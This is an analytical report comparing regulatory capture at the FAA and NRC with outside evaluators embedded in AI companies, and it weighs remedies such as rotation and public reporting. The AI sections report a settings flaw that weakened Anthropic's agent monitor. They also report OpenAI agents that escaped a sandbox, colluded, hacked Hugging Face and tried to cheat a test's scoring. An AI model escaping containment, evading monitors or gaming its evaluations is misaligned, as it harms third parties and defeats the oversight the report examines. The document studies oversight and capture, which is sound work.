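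The FAA had similar trouble with Southwest more than a decade later. *Audit finds poor FAA oversight of Southwest put passengers at risk* (Creedy, 2020) reports that government auditors found the agency had let the airline fly aircraft whose condition was unknown. According to AVweb's *DOT*, Southwest had made more than 150,000 flights, with 17.2 million passengers, on second-hand aircraft that did not meet American standards. The auditors said the FAA had accepted the airline's argument that the problems posed little risk. Many of the people involved in 2007 had presumably left by then, so the later failure suggests that the agency's own habits were part of the problem.

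### FAA managers who overruled their engineers

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's 737 MAX investigation also covered two disputes in which FAA engineers objected to a Boeing design and their managers sided with the company. These engineers worked for the government, not Boeing.

One dispute concerned the cables that move the 737 MAX's rudder. FAA specialists worried that if an engine broke apart, the fragments could cut the cables and leave the pilots unable to control the plane. They wanted Boeing to protect the cables better. Boeing argued that a redesign was impractical, and FAA managers accepted its position.

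The other concerned the larger 787. Boeing had removed some of the copper foil that protected the wings against lightning, which could ignite the fuel inside them. FAA specialists rejected the change in early 2019, but managers reversed the decision after Boeing appealed. Boeing had by then built about 40 aircraft with less foil, so rejecting the change would have been very expensive for the company. That could put pressure on managers even if they had no personal ties to Boeing.

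A manager can overrule an engineer without giving in to industry, because engineers can be too cautious and someone has to decide when a small risk is acceptable. Neither design had caused an accident when the committee reported, but this is weak evidence that they were safe, because both dangers would arise only in rare circumstances. The specialists lost both disputes after Boeing pressed its case with their superiors, which is stronger evidence that Boeing influenced the decisions. A newly appointed engineer who raised either objection would probably have lost too.

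In August 2020, the same committee released a survey of the FAA's safety staff, which the MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit research organisation, had conducted for the agency. The survey suggests that many staff thought the problem was wider. Many respondents believed that senior leaders cared too much about the industry's business goals and did not have to answer for their safety decisions. Some also feared retaliation if they reported a problem.

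The survey cannot show whether the managers were wrong, because staff may have answered with the 737 MAX crashes in mind, and people whose advice a manager has rejected are likely to think badly of that manager's motives. Still, the responses show that distrust of senior leaders extended well beyond the specialists in these two disputes. An engineer who expects to lose an argument, or to suffer for starting it, may stop raising objections.

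### The fire tests that stopped in a day

In August 2019 the NRC was running experiments on high-energy arcing faults, violent electrical failures that can start fires. The NRC says they can damage several safety systems before a plant's fire protection has time to work. It had added them to its programme for unresolved safety issues in 2016. Its preliminary analysis had found that a larger zone of damage could significantly increase the risk at some plants, depending on their layout.

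Representatives of the nuclear industry then met NRC managers in private and asked them to halt the experiments. A manager ordered the experiments stopped the same day. The NRC Office of the Inspector General found that the meeting broke the agency's rules. Outsiders may request private meetings to exchange general information, but should not use them to discuss technical details that could affect a decision. The NRC must announce meetings about such details beforehand and publish a summary afterwards.

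The visitors said they were concerned about the test procedures, and the manager agreed. Stopping a badly designed experiment can be sensible, so the speed of the decision alone does not show that the manager put the industry's interests first. But the NRC later ran the cancelled experiments using essentially the same procedures. Either the concerns were not serious enough to justify stopping, or the agency eventually ignored serious concerns. The first seems more likely.

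The NRC Office of the Inspector General concluded that the undocumented contacts had influenced a regulatory decision. The NRC spent about $437,000 on incomplete experiments it could not use and about $377,000 repeating the work. The delay probably mattered more than the money, because the agency went longer without results on a hazard it had been studying for three years.

Resident inspectors had no part in this decision, so a rule about how long they stay could not have prevented it. Publicity might have helped, because a manager who has to announce a meeting and publish what happened will find it harder to grant a request within hours. The NRC has since written a procedure for private meetings and promised to add it to its formal rules. The procedure is not public, so outsiders cannot easily check whether managers follow it.

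### Where new inspectors would help

| Decision | Who knew about the problem | Who decided | Would a new person on site have helped? | Best-supported explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not investigating the rust at Davis-Besse | Residents knew the signs, and specialists elsewhere knew what they could mean | The residents and the regional office | Only with better training | Missing knowledge |
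| Delaying the Davis-Besse shutdown | Headquarters staff knew that cracks were likely | Senior NRC officials | No | Possible influence higher up |
| Letting Southwest's aircraft fly | The supervisor and two inspectors who objected | The supervisor | Yes, if the supervisor had been new | Identification, encouraged by agency policy |
| Accepting Boeing's rudder cables and wings | FAA specialists | FAA managers | No | Influence higher up, or honest disagreement |
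| Halting the fire tests | NRC researchers | An NRC manager | No | Influence higher up |

Of these cases, only Southwest gives much support to the idea that people assigned to one host come to identify with it, and there the supervisor was the one who went wrong. The NRC limits the length of residents' tours, but the reasons for that limit apply at least as strongly to anyone who can excuse a host or dismiss a resident's concerns. Rotating supervisors would affect fewer people and leave experienced inspectors in place. But it would not address the lack of knowledge at Davis-Besse, and new managers might accept a company's arguments just as readily if their agency rewarded them for it.

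Other remedies would make it harder for senior officials to give way unnoticed. The DOT Office of Inspector General wanted the FAA to create an independent office that would investigate FAA employees' safety concerns and report directly to the agency's head or deputy head. The FAA instead pointed to a new reporting system inside its existing safety organisation. The inspector general called this response unacceptable because employees would still depend on the organisation that had mishandled their concerns.

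GAO recommended that the NRC write specific guidance on when to shut down a plant, but the NRC disagreed. With such guidance, officials would know how much evidence they need, even if a company still complained about the cost. If they also recorded their reasons, an outsider could see whether they had applied the standard.

Good inspectors still matter when their superiors are the problem. The two who objected at Southwest could not make their agency act, but they knew the airline well enough to give Congress a detailed complaint, and the FAA proposed its fine after they spoke up. New inspectors might have been just as willing to object, but they would have had less evidence.

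## Outside evaluators inside AI companies in 2026

Outside evaluators have worked in AI companies' offices only since March 2026. Before that, they mostly tested a model by sending it tasks over the internet and studying its responses. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that this kind of testing misses many of the risks from AI that a company uses internally. Developers of the most capable models, often called frontier AI, now use them to write code, run experiments and help train other models. The danger depends on what a model can access inside the company, what staff ask it to do and how closely anyone monitors it. Remote testers see little of this, much as the NRC's travelling inspectors saw little of a reactor's daily operation.

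In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators usually work on site and have roughly the same access to a developer's systems, staff and documents as an employee. The first two assessments were short, and each covered a small part of the company's work.

### Three weeks at Anthropic

In March 2026, David Rein of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI, spent three weeks testing safeguards at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. He examined part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The purpose was to test whether an agent could work against the company undetected.

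According to METR (2026), Anthropic gave Rein substantial access to the relevant systems and made staff available to answer his questions. He found several new weaknesses, and Anthropic fixed some of them, one in less than a day. Rein concluded that the monitoring would very likely catch at least some attacks by a badly misaligned model within days or weeks, but would be much less likely to catch any particular attack. None of his findings severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's published report on the risk of sabotage by its model.

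Part of this reassurance came from the models' lack of skill. Rein collected 32 ideas for getting around Anthropic's controls, half good and half bad, and asked models to tell them apart. The best model got 59% right, compared with about 50% for guessing. A human researcher got about 90% right on a sample of 12. Rein also wrote that much of his confidence in the system depended on models not knowing how it worked. His conclusions therefore apply to the models of early 2026, and a more capable model might do much better.

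Rein's full 26-page report went to Anthropic. Within METR, only some staff received a copy, which was redacted. METR published a short description in March and fuller findings in May, in a wider report on several AI companies. Charnock and colleagues note that the wider report leaves out some supporting context without marking each omission, so readers cannot tell how much is missing. They also point out that METR described no formal procedure to follow if Anthropic refused to fix a serious problem.

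### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 AI agents at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke out of a restricted environment during a test of their hacking skills. They then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. Two people from METR and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for six days between 29 July and 16 August.

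METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists the seven questions that OpenAI and the evaluators agreed on. Most concerned what the agents did, why they did it and whether they tried to hide it. OpenAI chose the period to be examined, 26 June to 13 July. The scope excluded the company's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans for repairs. It also excluded earlier incidents during training and the agents' continuing break-in to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The evaluators could therefore describe how the agents behaved but had no mandate to judge whether OpenAI had taken proper care.

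They found that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of these had joined the attack. The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI scored the test so they could cheat on it.

On their first two visits, the evaluators worked from about 285 records of agents' actions and reasoning. When they pointed out that this left gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a larger set, bringing the total to about 1,300. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. But they could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had closed to its own researchers too. They had to ask OpenAI for data because they could not retrieve it from the company's systems themselves.

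The extra visits helped the evaluators correct a mistake. Until the third visit, they thought a word in the agents' messages referred to a stage of a project, when it was an agent's name. Most nuclear residents need a year or more to learn a plant, so evaluators who spend six days at an AI company can easily make mistakes like this.

The records were so long that the evaluators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which made errors that nobody noticed for some time. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same OpenAI model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that the model often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading, and METR could not rule out that the model had lied. METR was relying on its host's software much as a resident inspector relies on the plant's engineers.

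METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted free use of the company's models and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth in six days. OpenAI also raised the speed at which the evaluators could use the models tenfold over the three visits. The free use gave METR no money to keep or spend elsewhere, so it was hardly a bribe. But the evaluators could not have analysed so much data in the time without this access, which OpenAI could have refused to give.

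OpenAI let METR describe the general scope and terms of the work, but could remove any other non-public information from the published report. The private version contained more than 100 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where the report said so. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says the evaluators' analysis was 91 pages long and the account OpenAI published the same day was 37. METR had not seen OpenAI's account beforehand and did not check its claims.

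OpenAI also commented on the draft, and METR changed some of its structure, emphasis and tone in response. METR said in a footnote that its work depends on strong relationships with AI companies and that it did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It wrote that these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions. Few overseers admit such influence so openly. Six days is too short for evaluators to become very attached to their host, so the pressure probably came mainly from METR's need for future invitations.

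### From pledges to agreements

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to host embedded evaluators. Charnock and colleagues report that he promised the evaluators ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions like those of Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then also promised evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed more general support.

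On 18 September more than 100 people signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They included Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate for his work on neural networks, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The signatories set five conditions:

- Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. AI companies do not own or govern them, do other significant business with them or make payment depend on what they find.
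- Each company hosts several evaluation organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators can explain their methods, access and findings in public, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company has a limited time to request redactions, and only for specific reasons such as security or privacy.
- Companies do not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators have funding that would survive such conclusions.
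- Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

These conditions mostly guard against material capture. The signatories would let a company pay its evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the findings. Evaluators could still worry about losing the next contract, though secure funding would help with that. The signatories did not ask for rotation, a limit on how long anyone stays or a cooling-off period, but evaluators might have to disclose a job offer from the host as a conflict of interest.

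Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. It is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. It wants evaluators to own no shares in the company they evaluate and to be financially and operationally independent of it. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it would let evaluators see the evidence and report their conclusions.

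The METR team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. But it cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis, according to 春夏冬's Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026).

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Their access will depend on what each assessment needs and will include "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of what Altman promised on 12 September. That seems right, since an employee's access is normally broader than one project requires. OpenAI described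 the agreements as a first phase, so it may widen the access later.

The four organisations will do different jobs. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful actions. It can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers but will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. He also cites a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

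Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether models try to do so in tests or in use inside the company, and whether anyone could detect it from the models' reasoning. If all six work full time, the pilot will take about 500 person-days, compared with about 33 for the first two embedded assessments combined.

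| Host and evaluator | People | Length of stay | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR, March 2026 | 1 | Three weeks | The full report stayed private; METR published fuller findings in May |
| OpenAI, METR and Redwood, July–August 2026 | 3 | Two days planned, six in the end | OpenAI could remove any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms |
| Anthropic and METR, since October 2026 | 6 | Ongoing | Anthropic can require redaction of certain sensitive findings |
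| OpenAI and Apollo Research, agreed in November 2026 | 6 | Four months | OpenAI can request removal of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo's agreement also limits its use of conversations with employees, which are one of the main benefits of being on site. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo cannot publish information from these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Suppose an engineer mentions over lunch that a monitoring tool often fails. Apollo's team can test the tool and publish what they find. But if they have no access to the tool and OpenAI declines to confirm the problem, they can tell the public only that OpenAI would not confirm something. An NRC resident who hears about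 a faulty pump can inspect it without the licensee's permission.

Before it signed, Apollo Research warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published at the end of September, that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies gave the evaluators' findings little weight.

### A detailed proposal for permanent evaluators

After the September pledges, Charnock and colleagues wrote their paper to help companies and evaluators work out the details. They want evaluators to examine, at a minimum, how a company monitors and restricts the AI agents it uses internally and whether its models behave as intended.

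Charnock and colleagues compare three lengths of stay for evaluators. A fixed period is easy to plan, but evaluators may run out of time, as they would have at OpenAI without the extra visits. A flexible period lasts until evaluators have answered their questions, but it is harder to staff and may leave a long gap before the next review. The researchers recommend the third option, a continuous presence, because AI companies change their systems so quickly that findings soon go out of date. Evaluators who stay can also check whether fixes worked, and will already know the systems when something goes wrong.

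They cite the NRC's resident inspectors as one of their models, and their reasoning is close to GAO's 1983 argument for keeping experienced inspectors in place. That reasoning may be even stronger for AI, because a nuclear plant changes slowly and a regional inspector's knowledge of it stays useful for years, while a developer may change its models, tools and monitoring within months. But such rapid change also weakens the case for very long stays, since much of what an evaluator learned three years ago will no longer apply.

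Charnock and colleagues address the main danger of a continuous presence in a single sentence of their discussion of duration. They acknowledge that long-term proximity could threaten evaluators' independence, and suggest that the evaluators' colleagues outside the company periodically review the findings. This resembles the NRC's supervision of its residents, and is just as unlikely to catch a problem that is missing from the findings. The reviewers would also need to see the evidence, and in March only some of METR's staff could see even a redacted version of Rein's report.

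They say more in their section on the terms of an assessment, where they recognise that evaluators might soften their findings if they depend on a company for future work or develop close relationships with its staff. They don't use the word identification, but the second concern comes close to it. They discuss three remedies:

- Rotating evaluators between successive reviews would reduce familiarity, but it would also lose knowledge of the company's systems and require more qualified people than may be available.
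- A cooling-off period before an evaluator could join the company or a competitor would reduce the temptation to please a future employer, but could make it harder to recruit evaluators.
- Disclosing financial, professional and personal conflicts would make some sources of bias visible. Charnock and colleagues think disclosure is likely to be especially important, because so few people have the right expertise that a ban on anyone with past ties to an AI company would be impractical.

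Their final recommendations include disclosure, editorial control, and a ban on significant commercial ties and on payments linked to findings. They omit rotation and cooling-off periods. Disclosure works best for conflicts that evaluators know they have. An evaluator who owns shares can declare them, but one who has gradually come to see risks as the company does may think there is nothing to declare.

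Rotating people between reviews also fits poorly with their main recommendation, since a continuous assessment has no separate reviews and so no obvious moment for anyone to leave. An evaluation organisation would have to set a term for each person instead. For example, METR could keep six people at Anthropic and replace two of them every four months. Nobody would stay longer than a year, and each pair of newcomers would join four colleagues who already knew the systems. But METR would need six new people a year, which may be more than it can spare.

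An earlier proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), was stricter about careers and money. It called for cooling-off periods when people move in either direction between AI companies and auditors. It also called for auditors to disclose their financial relationships, for companies to accept standard terms so that they could not shop around for a favourable auditor, and for researchers to look urgently for alternatives to having companies pay for their own audits. It favoured continuous monitoring too, but with automated checks for much of it and periodic reviews for things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture. This could keep information up to date without the same people spending years inside one company.

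Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every three months. The company would see each report first and could remove sensitive information, but could not remove a finding just because it was embarrassing. The evaluators would keep editorial control and say whether any removals affected their conclusions. This would give them a much stronger position than METR had at OpenAI in August.

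Evaluators would send their findings to a senior employee responsible for safety, who would have to oversee the company's response. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company would also have to publish which recommendations it accepted and why it rejected others. Charnock and colleagues would like the most serious unresolved concerns to reach a government body eventually, but think this may be hard to arrange while companies host evaluators voluntarily. Until then, everyone deciding how to respond to a finding would belong to the company or its oversight bodies. At Davis-Besse, by contrast, the final decision lay with a government agency that could close the plant.

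### What governments now ask for

Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI has presented its November agreements as a way to meet its commitments under the accord. If the government accepts this, a company could satisfy the accord with a project that lasts a few months and covers only a few topics.

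Illinois has gone further with SB 315, a law that requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year, as Charnock and colleagues note. The auditor checks whether the company has met the requirements of one section of the law, which include publishing a framework that explains, among other things, how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. This is a narrower job than deciding whether the company's AI is safe, and an auditor could probably do it in a yearly visit.

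The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. California's SB 53 requires developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months, but the developers write these themselves. Neither requires an evaluator to work inside a company continuously, so each company still decides whether to host permanent evaluators.

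### How AI evaluators compare with inspectors and designees

Like NRC residents, evaluators in AI companies work for an outside organisation, so the host does not control their salaries or promotions. But an NRC resident has a legal right to enter the plant, while an AI evaluator can see only what the company has agreed to show. In this respect evaluators are closer to Boeing's authorized representatives, whose employer controlled what they could see and how they could contact the FAA.

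No AI evaluator has yet stayed at one company long enough to test whether long residence leads evaluators to identify with their hosts. By early December 2026, METR's team had been at Anthropic under the new arrangement for about seven weeks, and Apollo's team will leave OpenAI after four months. METR's relationship with Anthropic is older than the arrangement, since METR had reviewed several of the company's risk reports over the previous year. Evaluators' attention could already be fading, as restaurant inspectors' seemed to by their second visit, but nobody appears to have measured this.

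| | NRC resident inspector | Boeing authorized representative | Evaluator in an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who employs and pays the overseer | The NRC | Boeing | An outside organisation; METR took no payment from OpenAI but used its models free of charge |
| How long the overseer stays | Up to ten years at one plant | No rotation to other companies | Six days to four months where the length is known; Anthropic has promised ongoing access |
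| Who controls access | The NRC, whose licensees must admit its inspectors | Boeing, as the employer | The AI company, under an agreement with the evaluator |
| Who must act on the findings | The licensee must correct the problem; the NRC decides on enforcement | The FAA, which reviews designees' work according to risk and issues the certificate | No outside body; the company decides how to respond |

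## Would long-term observers in AI labs take their hosts' side?

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, examines how AI companies can capture government policy, but months of working inside one company could also change an evaluator's judgement. There are no long stays to study yet, so the best evidence is how closely evaluators' working conditions resemble those that weakened other overseers, and the few reviews that evaluators have published.

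### Reasons to expect leniency

An NRC resident can compare a leak with a written limit, but an evaluator in an AI company often has no such standard. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of loss-of-control risk (the danger that people lose control of AI systems) "nascent", and considers even that generous. Companies do not make standardised safety claims that an evaluator could disprove. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control, and a model that does well on alignment tests may only have learned to pass them. Evaluators therefore have to rely heavily on their own judgement.

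METR's longest completed stay shows how much room this leaves. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate could be from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. It fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from other companies.

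METR disclosed this range, and there is no sign that it picked a figure to please anyone. But an evaluator who had come to favour the host could choose the method that best suited the host and defend every step of it. The resident nuclear inspector who has grown used to a worn backup pump is in much the same position. In AI, an outsider might not know which answer the host would prefer, because fast progress attracts investors but worries people concerned about safety.

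Kwak's description of the industries most prone to cultural capture also fits AI better than it fits nuclear power, because AI is both very technical and widely seen as the future.

Evaluators also often know the people they evaluate. The blogger SE Gyges makes the harshest version of this criticism in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026). Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to step aside if it were held to the legal standards of independence for accountants.

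*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports two more specific ties. One of the lead outside investigators of the attack on Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee had also recently left for METR. AI companies and safety officials replied that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the leading companies are well suited to evaluating models.

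That reply is fair about expertise, but it does not make the ties harmless. A time limit would do little about friendships that began before the job, as with the offshore drilling inspectors. Gyges goes further and says that METR cannot be captured because it was never independent. If that is right, evaluators are more like Boeing's designees, who were insiders from their first day, than like nuclear residents. Replacing one evaluator with another from the same circle of friends would then change very little. Still, there is evidence only that these ties exist, and nobody has shown that they changed a finding.

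Critics also point to some evaluators' links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good and has long worried about AI. Safety staff in the companies often share those worries. An evaluator who identifies with the safety team may be tougher on the company's managers than a stranger would be, but may also share the team's blind spots. If the evaluator and the team both believe that the company is more careful than its rivals, they may hesitate to publish anything that would help a rival get ahead.

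The prospect of a better-paid job with the host could also sway evaluators. METR is a nonprofit, while Gyges describes Anthropic as a trillion-dollar business, so an evaluator could probably earn far more by joining the host, especially if it pays partly in shares. No general rule requires AI evaluators to wait before joining a lab they have evaluated. The one recent move that Curi reports was in the other direction, from Anthropic to METR, but a single case is weak evidence of what evaluators expect to do next.

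People who leave an AI company may still own shares in it. Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold none, which deals with the most direct conflict of interest but not with the interests of the people who fund evaluators. According to Gyges, the main funders of Coefficient Giving, a large donor to AI safety work, are investors in Anthropic. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to reach METR, but admits having no proof. Such an indirect interest probably influences an evaluator much less than the prospect of a job.

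The most serious problem is that a company can withdraw access. Henry Papadatos, who runs the nonprofit SaferAI, told Curi that what the companies were doing was good but "only based on their goodwill". An evaluator who wants to be invited back therefore has a reason to be lenient, much as Gujarat's audit firms did. This pressure can arise even during a short stay, as METR acknowledged after six days at OpenAI.

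### Reasons to send them anyway

An outside evaluator is more independent but misses a great deal. During his three weeks at Anthropic, METR's David Rein found that changing one setting could make the company's monitoring system misclassify an AI agent's activity and be much less likely to check it. Charnock and colleagues note that METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems. A fully independent tester working over the internet would probably never have found it. As with resident nuclear inspectors, familiarity with the host would have to suppress a large share of findings to outweigh the advantage of inside access.

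Wills argues in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* that supervision may be the best way for governments to manage AI's risks without stifling innovation. Wills's longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, describes supervision as giving government staff the power to gather information and wide discretion in using it. Bank supervisors already work this way. Their discretion makes capture more dangerous, because a sympathetic supervisor can decide what to examine and how hard to press, and confidentiality hides many of those decisions. Wills accepts that supervisors sometimes face little accountability, but thinks they often do the job well. The article also lists remedies for capture, most of which could apply to evaluators in AI companies.

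| Remedy on Wills's list | What it could mean in an AI company | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation at least every five years | A new evaluator sees the systems afresh | Five years is a long time when systems change within one |
| Moving work off site | Evaluators do most of their analysis in their own offices | The company may not let its most sensitive data leave the building |
| A cooling-off period of several years | Evaluators cannot go straight to a job with the host | It discourages recruits in a field that has few |
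| Horizontal examinations, which review one issue across several hosts | One team compares how several companies monitor their AI agents | Every company has to give comparable access |
| Overlapping supervisors and outside peer review | Two organisations judge the same evidence | They may share friends, funders and beliefs |
| Hiring people with different views, and appointing a devil's advocate | Someone on the team has to argue that the host is wrong | Colleagues may ignore a person whose job is to disagree |

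American law already makes some senior bank examiners wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they have examined. A year is much shorter than Wills suggests, but it might be long enough in AI, where knowledge of a company's systems goes out of date quickly. Evaluators would lose less by waiting if their own organisation employed them throughout.

Horizontal examinations may be the most useful item on the list because they would let an evaluator compare the host with other companies. METR tried something similar for a report it published in May. It sent a detailed questionnaire to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and learned things that were not in public documents. But the companies supplied the answers themselves, so the quality of the comparison depended on their candour.

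Evaluators may not have to be based at the AI company. Much of the benefit of residency comes from continuous attention, which requires a steady flow of data, the right to ask for more, and people who know one company well enough to notice changes. Nuclear inspectors need to be on site because someone has to look at the pumps. Bank supervisors can do almost everything remotely, and British regulators tend not to keep staff permanently in banks' offices, although the OCC does at the largest American banks. AI companies also do most of their work on computers, so an evaluation team could follow a company from its own office and visit to examine the most sensitive material.

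Working from elsewhere would reduce the daily contact that leads evaluators to see themselves as colleagues of the host's staff, but it wouldn't change existing friendships or the host's power to end the arrangement. Charnock and colleagues prefer evaluators to be on site because they can talk to staff more easily and the company can control sensitive information more tightly. A sensible compromise would be to have some of the team on site and the rest elsewhere, and give both groups access to the same evidence.

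Public reports can also protect against leniency, because outsiders can dispute a conclusion if they can see the evidence behind it. This safeguard is weaker when the host can redact that evidence, as Anthropic could for METR's autumn stay. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR had the right to reveal that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

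Those rights make it hard for a company to censor a report secretly. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust the evaluators' judgement on the points where growing sympathy for the host would be hardest to notice.

A second evaluation organisation could examine the redacted evidence. Suppose each organisation has a 30% chance of being too lenient about a serious problem. The chance that both are too lenient is 9% if their mistakes are unrelated, but 30% if they always make the same mistakes. For METR, Apollo Research and the other organisations in this small field, the chance is probably somewhere in between. At OpenAI, four organisations have agreed to work on largely different questions. Together they can study more questions this way, but they can check each other's judgement only where their work overlaps.

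### What METR's criticism of Anthropic shows

On 20 October 2026, METR published a critical review of Anthropic's August risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the company's claim that there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing goals their developers did not intend. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because of its safeguards. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

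METR risked a lot by publishing this. Anthropic had announced METR's employee-like access only five days earlier, and other METR staff were still working at the company. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing from Anthropic but kept all its conclusions. This is good evidence against the idea that METR has too much at stake to criticise Anthropic at all.

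The review is much weaker evidence about people who work inside the company, because Jurkovic et al. did not have employee-like access. They based it entirely on Anthropic's internal risk report and described their work as "relatively lightweight". Rein was not a co-author. If anything, the review supports Charnock et al.'s suggestion that colleagues outside the company should check the findings of those who work inside it.

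An earlier review has much the same limitation. In May, about two months after Rein's stay, METR (2026) found that another section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR then published an updated review, which anticipated changes to the report.

A third review, which came out of the 11-week stay, is more relevant. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), evaluators with extensive access to private data agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low. But they had not simply adopted Anthropic's view, because they thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

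This is only weak evidence of independence. Suppose an independent evaluator would publish criticism like this 90% of the time, and one who had begun to favour the host would do so 50% of the time, since moderate criticism can make a company look open. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should then be only about 64% confident that the evaluator was independent. Further reviews by METR would add less, because they would come from the same organisation with the same incentives.

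Eleven weeks is also short compared with the years-long postings that worry supporters of tour limits. In both autumn reviews, METR accepted Anthropic's main conclusion that the risk was low. Evaluators would face a harder test if they thought a company should stop training or using a model, which could cost the company a great deal of money. The NRC faced that kind of decision at Davis-Besse and let the plant keep running.

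### Who should choose and pay the evaluators

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that the government authorise and supervise several private bodies to oversee AI developers. These bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance. Developers could choose whether to take part, and those that met a body's standards would gain protection from some lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. Ball argues that a central government regulator would adapt too slowly to AI.

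An AI company would gain less from winning over any one overseer if there were several. But if overseers compete for developers' business, the most lenient may attract the most customers. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this "race to the bottom".

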